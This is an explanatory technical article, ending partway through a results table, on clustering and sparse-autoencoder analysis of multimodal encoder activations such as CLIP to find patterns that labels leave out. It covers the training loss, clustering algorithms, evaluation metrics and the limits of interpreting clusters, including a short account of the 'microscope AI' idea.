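# Clustering the Hidden Representations of Multimodal Encoders to Find Unlabelled Patterns

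## Multimodal encoders and the patterns that labels leave out

A multimodal encoder is a neural network that maps two or more kinds of data, such as photographs and sentences, to vectors (lists of numbers). The vector for a photograph of a heron should be more similar to the vector for the words "a heron standing in a marsh" than to the vector for a bread recipe. Engineers mostly use these networks for search and classification, but scientists also use them to find patterns that nobody had marked in the data. An algorithm groups the vectors of a large collection without using any labels, and a person then looks for patterns in the groups. This is appealing in fields such as biology and medicine, where image archives have grown far beyond what experts could annotate by hand. It remains uncertain whether a given group reflects something about herons, or only something about the network and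 the way people collected the photographs.

### How CLIP learns from captions

The best-known multimodal encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for short texts, and both output vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the networks together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

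To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, CLIP uses their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

Training runs in batches of *N* image–text pairs. For each batch the computer works out the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image *i* with every text *j*. Only *N* of these *N* × *N* combinations are real pairs. It then adjusts both networks so as to lower the contrastive loss:

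$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability assigned to the text that came with image *i*, out of all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability assigned to the image that came with text *i*, out of all the images. The loss is low when both are close to 1, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The temperature τ, which the system also learns, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At the starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than a rival's is about four times as likely. At 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

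The batches were very large, at 32,768 pairs each. When a batch contains dozens of horses, the caption "a horse" does little to identify the right image, so the networks have to learn breed, setting, photographic style and any other details that help distinguish the pairs.

The formula compares images only with texts, so the distances between images, on which any clustering of images depends, arise indirectly through the texts. A true caption only has to be closer to its image than the competing captions are, not close in any absolute sense. In practice, images lie nearer to other images than to their own captions, a separation known as the modality gap.

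### Embeddings, layers and patches

A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for an input or part of it. The embedding is the final activation for the whole input, and it is used to compute the cosine similarity.

Many image encoders are transformers, which cut the picture into small squares called patches and carry an activation for each patch through every layer. An analyst can therefore group whole photographs by their embeddings, or group pieces of photographs by their patch activations. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the second course. They resized each image to give exactly 256 patches and discarded the activation that stands for the image as a whole, because they were after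 parts of animals, such as a fin or the head of a fish. (Their main encoder learned from images alone, but the procedure carries over to the image half of a multimodal one.)

The choice of layer also matters. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type encoder at Meta and tested each layer on tasks such as object detection, tracking and depth estimation. The intermediate layers often matched or beat specialised models, but in most cases performance then dropped steeply towards the output. The researchers suggest that the last layers lose general information about the scene as they build a single vector to match against a caption. A pattern absent from the final embeddings may therefore still be present several layers earlier.

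### What a fixed list of labels can report

A conventional classifier learns from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. The most commonly used version of ImageNet, for years the standard collection, has 1,000 categories. The classifier outputs only a probability for each category on the list. The correct label for a young gull is therefore the same as for an adult of its species, and any species missing from the list gets a wrong label. Adding a category requires collecting labelled examples and training again.

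CLIP loosens this restriction because a user can describe a new category in words, embed the description and find the images closest to it. But someone still has to think of the description. Clustering can find patterns that nobody has described, provided that the embeddings capture them.

There is good evidence that multimodal encoders learn patterns that their labels leave out. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, trained an encoder on 214 million images of living things, paired with their taxonomic, scientific and common names. Those names carry no information about an individual animal's age or sex. Yet the embeddings separated juveniles from adults and males from females, and the separation improved as the training data grew from one million images to the full set. The embeddings also separated freshwater fish from other fish. In a plot of Darwin's finches, the species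 lay roughly in order of beak size, which they did not with the original CLIP.

Gu and colleagues offer a proof of why training on species names need not squeeze all pictures of a species into a single point. When species are well separated, their average embeddings point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the loss constrains variation within a species only to the extent that it runs along those directions. Differences between a chick and its parent can spread out at right angles to all of them with almost no increase in the loss. This explains how such variation can survive training, but not how it got into the network. BioCLIP 2 started from a CLIP model that had already learned from some two billion web captions, and its later training also included some ordinary captions. Some of those captions presumably mention chicks and hens, so the distinction may have appeared in the training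 text even though it was never in the labels. The original model separated the groups less well, so the biological training clearly added something.

Some individual units inside CLIP also respond to patterns that nobody labelled. In 2021 OpenAI described one that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and another that responds to signs of digital alteration in a photograph. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They concluded that the information must be spread over many units, as a direction or some more complicated shape. Methods that work on whole vectors might find patterns like this, which examining units one at a time will miss.

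### Captions as human supervision

An encoder trained on captions still relies on human categories, because captions are a looser kind of label. Radford and colleagues call their method "natural language supervision", and human vocabulary also influenced which images they chose. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, which they took mainly from frequent words and article titles in the English Wikipedia and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English concepts. They kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. Images of things that have no common English word were therefore less likely to be included.

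People also leave a lot out of captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, an open collection of billions of captioned web images, for words that express position, number, negation and time, then read samples to check how often those words described something visible. They estimate that spatial relations appear in 0.1% of captions, negation in 0.1%, time in 0.2% and counts in 1.7%, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. As in ordinary conversation, people usually write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat to the left of a dog", and they don't mention what is absent. More data and larger models did not fix the resulting weaknesses. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't either, because speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

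This limits pattern-finding, though perhaps less than it seems to. Kamath and colleagues tested whether contrastive encoders could match an image to the best of several captions. A failure on that test may come from the text side, so it does not prove that the image activations lack the information. OpenAI found units in CLIP that appear to count. Still, training does little to make an encoder represent what captions seldom mention, and an analyst has no grounds for assuming that it does.

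Captions bring in prejudices along with categories. One of the units OpenAI examined was for the Middle East and was associated with terrorism. A cluster built on such an association would reflect a real pattern in what people post online, but it would be misleading about the Middle East itself.

### Three meanings of "missed"

Reports of this kind of work often announce patterns that people had missed. The word covers three situations, which call for different evidence.

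A pattern may be *absent from the labels* of a dataset even though any specialist would recognise it, as with age and sex in the BioCLIP 2 embeddings. Such patterns are easy to check, because someone can add the missing labels and count how often the method agrees with them. High agreement is evidence that the method works, but biologists learn nothing new about birds from it.

Some patterns are *uncatalogued*, meaning that specialists know them, perhaps only by eye, but no database or identification key records them. Beattie and colleagues give the example of a body feature that distinguishes subspecies but "is not formally cataloged". Since there are no recorded labels to score against, researchers check such a pattern by showing the images to people who know the animals.

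The pattern may also be *unknown* to anyone. Showing that such a pattern is real takes new evidence, such as a measurement on fresh specimens. Labels cannot confirm it, and if an expert recognised it, it would already be known. Beattie and colleagues tested their method on fish anatomy and on butterfly traits that biologists already use, and left the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

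Claims about "unknown concepts" can blur these categories, because a result that surprises a computer scientist may already be in standard field guides. *Position* (2025), which argues in favour of sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations down into a few learned directions), distinguishes tasks in which the concepts are inputs, fixed beforehand, from tasks in which they are outputs. This distinction is useful for separating methods, but a concept that is an output of the analysis may still be familiar to many specialists.

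### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is the name in AI safety research for the wider idea of learning from what a network has learned, without letting it act. Nick Cammarata coined the term, and Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of the thinking of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah was concerned that safety researchers had come to accept that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world, despite the dangers. The alternative was to train a model only to predict, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and leave people to act on the findings.

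Olah uses Google Translate to illustrate how a microscope differs from a system that answers questions. Google Translate gives its user translations, whereas a microscope would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate contains implicitly. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and put more hope in other uses of the same research, such as auditing models for faults before release. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists microscope AI among the field's possible applications in science, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes studying a model's internals as a way to learn from the model as well as to control it, with models of chess and Go as examples.

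### The encoder is not the data

Clustering an encoder's activations is a modest form of microscope AI and shares its main difficulty. The clusters describe how the encoder represents the data, which may not match the structure of the data or of the world behind it, and no method of inspection can recover a law that the model never learned. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports mixed results. In models of protein sequences, researchers have recovered recognisable biology, such as binding sites. In models of single cells, the internal patterns reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate which. In the starkest case, a model trained on the orbits of planets predicted their paths accurately, but probes of its internals found no sign of Newton's mechanics.

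An encoder can also represent properties of the data that are unrelated to the subject. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and processed. Using the embeddings of some CLIP-type models, a simple classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone more than 80% of the time. For a typical photograph in CLIP, 70% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for one conventional classifier. Part of that could reflect what people photograph with their phones, so in a separate test the researchers blanked out 95% of each image, enough to hide the subject. They could still use every CLIP-type model to predict the camera's manufacturer at about twice the chance rate or better.

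Many of the differences that Ramos and colleagues studied are too slight for the human eye, so a person looking through a cluster of images grouped by camera type would see only the subjects, and might well find something that they seem to have in common. Olah once compared a neural network to a telescope through which one learns about the stars, and remarked that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, but these differences often are not.

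## From activations to clusters

To cluster a collection of images, the analyst chooses which activations to use, normalises them, sometimes reduces their number of dimensions, runs a clustering algorithm, decides on the number of clusters and looks at the members of each one. A different choice at any of these steps can produce different clusters from the same images.

### Preparing the vectors

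CLIP's transformer encoders have an activation, also called a token, for each image patch. They also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the whole image. The last layer's class token, from which CLIP computes the embedding, is the usual starting point for grouping whole images, although the results of Bolya and colleagues are a reason to try earlier layers too. Researchers can also choose which vectors to use within a layer. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, experimented with both the tokens of the last attention layer and its keys, the vectors that help determine how much each patch draws on the others.

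Normalising means dividing each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. For two such vectors,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$$

Once the image vectors are scaled to unit length, ranking pairs of images by Euclidean distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, the measure used to train CLIP. Some researchers also subtract the collection's mean vector, which removes what all its images have in common.

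CLIP embeddings typically have 512 or 768 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this number by finding the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeping only the first few. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), which describes a way of generating an average image for a concept, takes this to an extreme by cutting a concept's image vectors to two dimensions before looking for varieties of the concept. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as an elliptical cloud and gives every image a probability of belonging to each one. Two dimensions were enough to separate the main varieties. However, PCA may discard a pattern found in only a few images, because such a pattern may add too little to the variation across the whole collection.

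### K-means

K-means is the most common clustering algorithm. The analyst picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm looks for the *k* centroids, and the assignment of vectors to them, that minimise

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of image *i*, $c(i)$ is its cluster and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centroid of that cluster. There are far too many possible groupings to try them all. Instead, the algorithm starts from *k* provisional centroids, often vectors picked at random from the data, and alternates two steps:

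1. Assign every vector to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.

Neither step can increase *J*, and the algorithm stops when a pass changes no assignments.

Six vectors of length 1 in a plane are enough to follow the procedure by hand. They point at 0, 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, so they form two clear groups of three. Suppose the starting centroids are badly placed, at 10 and 20 degrees.

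| Pass | Centroids | First cluster | Second cluster | *J* after assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° and 20° | 0°, 10° | 20°, 80°, 90°, 100° | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5° and 74° | 0°, 10°, 20° | 80°, 90°, 100° | 0.39 |
| 3 | 10° and 90° | 0°, 10°, 20° | 80°, 90°, 100° | 0.12 |

In the first pass, the vector at 20 degrees sits exactly on the second centroid, so it joins the wrong group. The first centroid then moves to the mean of the vectors at 0 and 10 degrees, which points at 5 degrees. The second moves to the mean of the other four, (0.23, 0.83), which points at about 74 degrees. The vector at 20 degrees is now much closer to the first centroid, so the second pass moves it to the correct group. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

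From a bad starting point, k-means can settle on a grouping that another pass won't improve, even though a better one exists, so analysts usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest *J*. It works best when the groups are compact and of roughly similar spread, and it is fast enough for millions of images. Its main drawback for finding unusual patterns is that it assigns every vector to a cluster. If the example had a seventh vector at 45 degrees, far from everything else, k-means would put it in the first group and shift that group's centroid from 10 to about 19 degrees.

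### Density-based and graph methods

DBSCAN, which dates from 1996, finds regions where vectors are crowded together. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A vector with at least that many others within the radius is a core point. The algorithm joins core points that lie within the radius of each other, adds any other vectors within the radius of a core point and marks the rest as noise. With a radius of 15 degrees and a minimum of two neighbours, it finds the same two groups in the example and leaves the stray vector at 45 degrees out of both.

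DBSCAN calculates the number of clusters, and the clusters can have any shape. This suits data with irregular groups and many outliers, but DBSCAN can also merge groups that an analyst would rather keep separate. Suppose the example had vectors at 35, 50 and 65 degrees instead of the one at 45. No gap between neighbouring vectors would then exceed 15 degrees, and DBSCAN would merge all nine vectors into one cluster. It can similarly merge photographs of juvenile and adult animals when the data includes every age in between.

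A single radius also fails when some groups are dense and others sparse. HDBSCAN examines all radii instead. As the radius shrinks, large clusters split into smaller ones, and the algorithm keeps those that persist over a wide range. The analyst mainly has to choose the minimum cluster size. Both methods have trouble with hundreds of dimensions, where distances between vectors tend to become similar and density is hard to estimate, so people usually reduce the number of dimensions first.

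Graph methods begin by linking each image to its nearest neighbours, perhaps 15 of them, and then work only with the links. The Leiden algorithm looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. In its most common form it tries to maximise the modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}\left(A_{ij}-\gamma\,\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if images *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the number of links image *i* has, and *m* is the total number of links. The fraction inside the brackets is the expected number of links between *i* and *j* if the links were random. The resolution γ takes the place of *k*, and raising it gives more and smaller clusters. Leiden moves images between clusters wherever this increases *Q*, splits clusters that are poorly connected inside, then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats.

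Leiden considers only near neighbours, so it handles long or curved groups in many dimensions well. Biologists routinely use it to group cells by gene activity. It has no noise category, so it assigns even outliers to clusters. All these methods can also find clusters in pure noise, a problem covered in a later section.

### Choosing the number and looking inside

One common aid to choosing *k* is the silhouette coefficient. For each vector, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

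$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. After the first pass of the worked example, the vector at 20 degrees is on average 70 degrees from the rest of its own cluster and 15 degrees from the other one, so *s* is −0.79. The second pass turns this into +0.79. An analyst can average the silhouette over all vectors for several values of *k* and prefer the highest, although it measures only how well the clusters separate in the encoder's space. Whether the same clusters come back in a repeated run is a separate matter, also for later.

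In practice, the number of clusters often depends on what they are for. In *MixAtlas*, Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose a mixture of images for training a model that answers questions about pictures. They embedded their training images with a large CLIP model, normalised the embeddings and ran k-means with *k* = 10. They also tried 5 and 20, but chose 10 because it gave reasonably specific clusters while keeping the number of possible mixtures small enough to search.

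People named the clusters only after they had formed, by looking at a small random sample of images from each and describing whatever dominated. Seven clusters got names such as "natural landscapes & scenery", "sports & achievement" and "informational graphics". One was miscellaneous. The remaining two were stock photographs, one cluster from the agency Alamy and the other from its competitor Shutterstock.

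Two of the ten clusters reflect which agency the images came from, probably because each agency prints a watermark across its previews and CLIP responds to written words as well as to objects. The agencies sell pictures of much the same things, so the subject is unlikely to explain the split. The algorithm worked correctly, since the images in each of these clusters do have something in common, but an analyst who looked only at the subjects might have invented another explanation.

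A cluster can evidently still be useful for choosing training data even if it doesn't correspond to a kind of thing in the world. Wen and colleagues trained small models on many different mixtures and checked how each cluster's share of the mixture correlated with test scores. The share of informational graphics correlated at 0.95 with the score on questions about charts. Even the two agencies differed. A larger share of Alamy images was associated with better results on one broad test (a correlation of 0.44), whereas a larger share of Shutterstock images was associated with slightly worse results on all the tests. Weighting the clusters by the best mixture raised a larger model's average score by 17.6% over the strongest alternative, but by only 1.0% when the researchers repeated the exercise with a newer model.

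### Clustering patches instead of whole images

An embedding summarises an entire photograph, so photographs in the same cluster are alike overall. A rare detail in one corner may hardly affect the embedding. Clustering patch activations treats each piece of the image as a separate item, so one photograph can contribute to many clusters, such as fur, grass, sky and the edge of a fence. This also means there are many more vectors to cluster. The CLIP model that Wen and colleagues used divides an image into 24 × 24 patches, so a million images yield 576 million vectors.

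Most patches in a typical photograph show background, which would take up many of the clusters, so Sammani and Deligiannis remove it first. For each image, they build a graph from the similarity of every pair of patches. They then use one of the graph's eigenvectors to split the patches into two groups with only weak links between them, a simple form of spectral clustering. They keep the group that the method identifies as most prominent, pool the remaining patches from many images and run k-means or PCA on them. In pictures of dogs, the resulting clusters correspond to parts such as the snout or the ears.

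By the last layer, each patch's activation contains information from the rest of the image, so identical squares of brown fur can have different activations on a dog and on a bear. The training loss compares only the final embedding with the caption, so it affects patch activations indirectly. K-means also puts each patch in exactly one cluster, so a patch of wet, brown, curly fur can join a cluster for wetness or one for curls, but not both.

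### Recent methods and their scores

Researchers have developed many alternatives to k-means that start from a pretrained encoder. Most of them leave the encoder as it is and train a small network on top. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4Cluster*, ran 17 methods under the same conditions, on 15 labelled datasets for their main comparison. They measured success mostly by how well the clusters agree with the labels. The simplest of their measures is clustering accuracy:

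$$\mathrm{ACC}=\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i=p(c(i))\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image *i* and *p* pairs each cluster with a different label. The calculation uses whichever pairing gives the highest score, and counts the share of images whose label matches that of their cluster.

One family of methods relies on rate reduction. The coding rate of a set of *n* vectors with *d* dimensions is roughly the number of bits needed to record each of them to within an error ε:

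$$R(Z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\right)$$

The rate is high when the vectors, which are the columns of the matrix *Z*, spread out in many directions, and low when they lie along a few. CPP trains a small network to make the rate of the whole collection high while keeping the average rate within clusters low. Ideally, each cluster ends up with its own few directions, at right angles to those of the other clusters. TEMI instead trains its network to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours.

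Text-guided methods also use the text encoder. TAC runs k-means on the image vectors, then searches WordNet for nouns that clearly match one of the centroids. It builds a text vector for each image from the nouns closest to it, attaches this to the image vector and runs k-means again. The method in *On the Provable Importance of Gradients for Language-Assisted Image Clustering* (2025) is similar but filters the nouns differently. NTK-SC links images that are both visually similar and close to the same nouns, then applies spectral clustering to the resulting graph. *Learning Deep Modality-Shared Self-Expressiveness for Image Clustering with Textual Information* (2026) proposes a model that looks for a single grouping that fits both the image and text vectors.

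These are the accuracies that Hu and colleagues report, in percent, for the largest encoder they tested:

| Dataset | K-means | CPP (rate reduction) | TEMI (neighbours) | NTK-SC (text-guided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | 68.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 90.9 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 77.6 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars (196 models) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
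| Aircraft (100 variants) | 30.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories) | 50.5 | 48.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| Places-365 (365 kinds of scene) | 32.1 | 28.2 | 36.7 | 35.9 |

Plain k-means is hard to beat on easy data and does better than rate reduction on ImageNet-1K. Text helps a great deal with dog breeds, which have familiar names, and much less with aircraft variants. With a smaller encoder, text-guided methods scored more than five points below the best image-only method on photographs of food. Hu and colleagues suggest that the nouns may be too coarse for distinctions that depend on subtle visual details. Text guidance is risky when looking for patterns without names, because pulling images towards dictionary nouns favours groups that the dictionary already has.

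Some of the gains would also be hard to reproduce on an unlabelled archive. Hu and colleagues gave every method the correct number of categories and searched for the settings that maximised its performance, except for k-means, which has no such settings. These datasets are mostly well balanced between categories, unlike most scientific collections. Hu and Peng also helped develop NTK-SC.

### Several clusterings of one collection

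You can group the same photographs of flowers by species or by colour, and both groupings are valid. *CoTeMIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods find such alternatives. One of its datasets, Clevr4-10k, consists of computer-generated scenes that vary in the shape, colour, texture and number of objects, with ten possibilities for each. K-means clusters of CLIP embeddings matched the shape labels with 78% accuracy and the colour labels with 12%, which is little better than chance. With the newer encoder SigLIP, accuracy rose to 94% for shape but was still only 11% for colour.

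The embeddings still encoded colour. To extract it, Wang and colleagues have a language model list possible values for each property and combine them into sentences. Each full sentence ("A rose with red blossoms") has a partner that mentions only the property of interest ("The blossoms are red"). They then train a small network on the text embeddings to place partners close together and sentences about different colours far apart. Because images and texts share an embedding space, the network also works on images. K-means on its output matched the colour labels with 90% accuracy, and the full method reached 94.5% for colour and 96.5% for shape. That method did much worse on the number of objects (35%) and on texture (34%).

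No one had to label any images, but someone had to choose colour as the basis for grouping them. The same is true of *CIM-Embed* (2026), which trains embeddings to follow a written instruction about how to group things. In tests on 449 grouping tasks with products from 50 categories, improving the quality of the groups did not guarantee that the model would switch reliably when the instruction changed.

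### Why agreement with labels cannot measure discovery

On Clevr4-10k, an algorithm that sorted every image perfectly by colour would score only about 10% against the shape labels. Real datasets rarely have four sets of labels, so researchers usually cannot tell whether a low score means that the clusters are bad or that they group the images by another property.

The problem remains even when no cluster mixes labels. Suppose a collection of photographs shows two gull species, with equal numbers of juveniles and adults of each, and the labels give only the species. One method finds two clusters, one for each species. Another finds four, separating juveniles from adults within each species without error. The first method has an accuracy of 100%, but the second has an accuracy of 50%, because each label can match only one cluster and the images in the other two clusters count as errors. The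 second method also loses points on more forgiving measures. It scores 0.67 out of 1 on normalised mutual information, which compares the information shared by clusters and labels with the total in each, and 0.50 on the adjusted Rand index, which checks pairs of images and corrects for chance. It therefore scores lower than the first method on all three measures, even though it found a pattern missing from the labels. In benchmarks that set the number of clusters to the number of labels, it could not have found four clusters at all.

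Some researchers try to get around this by hiding some of the labels. In *CLIP-GCD*, Ouldnoughi, Kuo and Kira (2023) gave their system labelled images from half of the categories in each dataset and had it sort unlabelled images from all of them. The labelled images stayed fixed in the right clusters, while k-means could form new clusters for the rest. Adding captions retrieved from a large text collection improved the results on the hidden categories. This tests rediscovery, and it is harder than ordinary clustering because the system has to separate new categories from the labelled ones. However, people had already named all the hidden categories, and most of them probably appear in the captions used to train CLIP. The researchers also assumed that the total number of categories was known.

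A good result on such a test is a reason to take a method's other clusters seriously, at least for patterns of a similar kind. It does not help judge a particular cluster that matches no label. Such a cluster may contain juvenile gulls or photographs with the same watermark, and both count as the same error in the score.

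## Sparse features as an alternative to clusters

K-means assigns each activation to only one cluster, so it needs a separate cluster for every combination of properties. Suppose patches of fur can be wet or dry, straight or curly, and black, brown or white. That makes 12 clusters, and none corresponds to wetness alone. To study wet fur, an analyst would have to notice that six of the clusters contain it. Seven descriptions would be enough if each patch could have more than one. The difference grows quickly, since 20 yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations.

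A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give an activation several descriptions at once. It breaks the activation down into a sum of directions, called features, from a large learned set and gives each one a strength. The expectation that these directions are meaningful comes from a hypothesis about how networks store information.

### Superposition

A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

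In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

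The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one property is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbours, and −0.81 along each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct property, at a reduced strength of 0.69. But if two properties that are not neighbours are present together, their sum points along the direction between them. The same procedure then detects the property in that direction, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are uncommon.

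Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work since then. A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition if the directions are all at right angles but rotated away from the units, although people often treat such a unit as a sign of superposition. The number of dimensions a network needs also depends on how one reads the values back. With a single linear map, it grows nearly as the square of the number of properties present at once. With a search for a sparse combination that fits the activation, it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of properties present. Nobody has the true list of properties in a trained network, so researchers have to estimate the directions from the activations.

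### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An SAE takes an activation *x*, works out a strength $f_j$ for each of its *n* features, and rebuilds the activation from their directions $v_j$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_j\,v_j$$

The encoder, on the left, compares the activation with one learned pattern per feature, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The decoder, on the right, adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. The vector *b* is a constant starting point. There are usually many more features than dimensions, so training has to discourage the SAE from using all of them at once. The original loss does this with a penalty on the strengths:

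$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Training also keeps every direction at length 1, because longer directions with smaller strengths would otherwise reduce the penalty without making fewer features active. The calculation uses no labels. To interpret a feature, a person looks at the images or patches where it is strongest.

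The penalty pushes all strengths towards zero, even those of features that belong in the sum. A TopK SAE instead keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and the analyst chooses the number of active features directly. The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the penalty for the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. But a fixed *k* gives a patch of empty sky as many features as a patch of a crowded market. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties on the strengths before the selection, with the aim of making the features of vision encoders easier to interpret.

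Matryoshka SAEs address another fault, known as absorption. If an SAE has a feature for birds and one for herons, a picture of a heron should activate both. It is cheaper, though, to include the direction for "bird" in the heron feature and leave the bird feature off. An analyst would then have a bird feature that ignores herons. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces this fault in artificial data, where a standard SAE switched off a general feature whenever a more specific one was active. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation several times, using only the first *m* features for several values of *m*:

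$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert^2$$

A sparsity penalty is optional. The first few features must reconstruct the activation without the rest, so they become general, and the later ones add detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in tests on a language model, this greatly reduced both absorption and splitting, where one property is divided among several features, but did not eliminate them.

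### K-means as the extreme case

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) shows that k-means is a restricted form of a sparse autoencoder. If the encoder may activate only one feature for each input, always with strength 1, then all inputs that activate the same feature have the same reconstruction. Training places this reconstruction at the mean of those inputs, so it is a centroid, and the reconstruction error is the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises.

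Unlike hard clustering, a sparse autoencoder allows several features to be active at once, each weakly or strongly. Even with only two of 16,384 features active at a time, there are 134 million possible combinations.

Another way to extend k-means is to fit a separate PCA inside each cluster. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate method of a broad family has this form, and in a small test on 100 points, an SAE's error fell between that of k-means and that of the extended version. But the directions inside one cluster are unrelated to those inside another, so brown fur could have one direction among dogs and a different one among bears. An SAE is less accurate than the extended version but uses the same directions everywhere, so one can search a whole archive for a single property.

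### Rediscovering objects in photographs

Beattie and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these methods for finding visual patterns. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet photographs. The activations came from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. They then ran a rediscovery test on ADE20K, another set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. Its labels sort patches into 151 classes, such as person, road and toilet.

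For each class, the researchers looked for the single feature whose strength best predicted whether a patch belonged to that class. They did not allow combinations because they wanted features that a person could browse one at a time. They ranked all patches by that prediction and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every patch in the class ranks above every patch outside it. Coverage is the share of classes whose best feature reaches an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity measures how many of the 16 patches on which a feature is strongest share a label.

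The comparison included k-means with 16,384 clusters, PCA, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF). SemiNMF also rebuilds activations from directions with non-negative strengths, but it does not require most of those strengths to be zero. The last row is for the Perception Encoder, the image–text encoder that Bolya and colleagues trained.

| Method | Active per patch | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
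|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Plain SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
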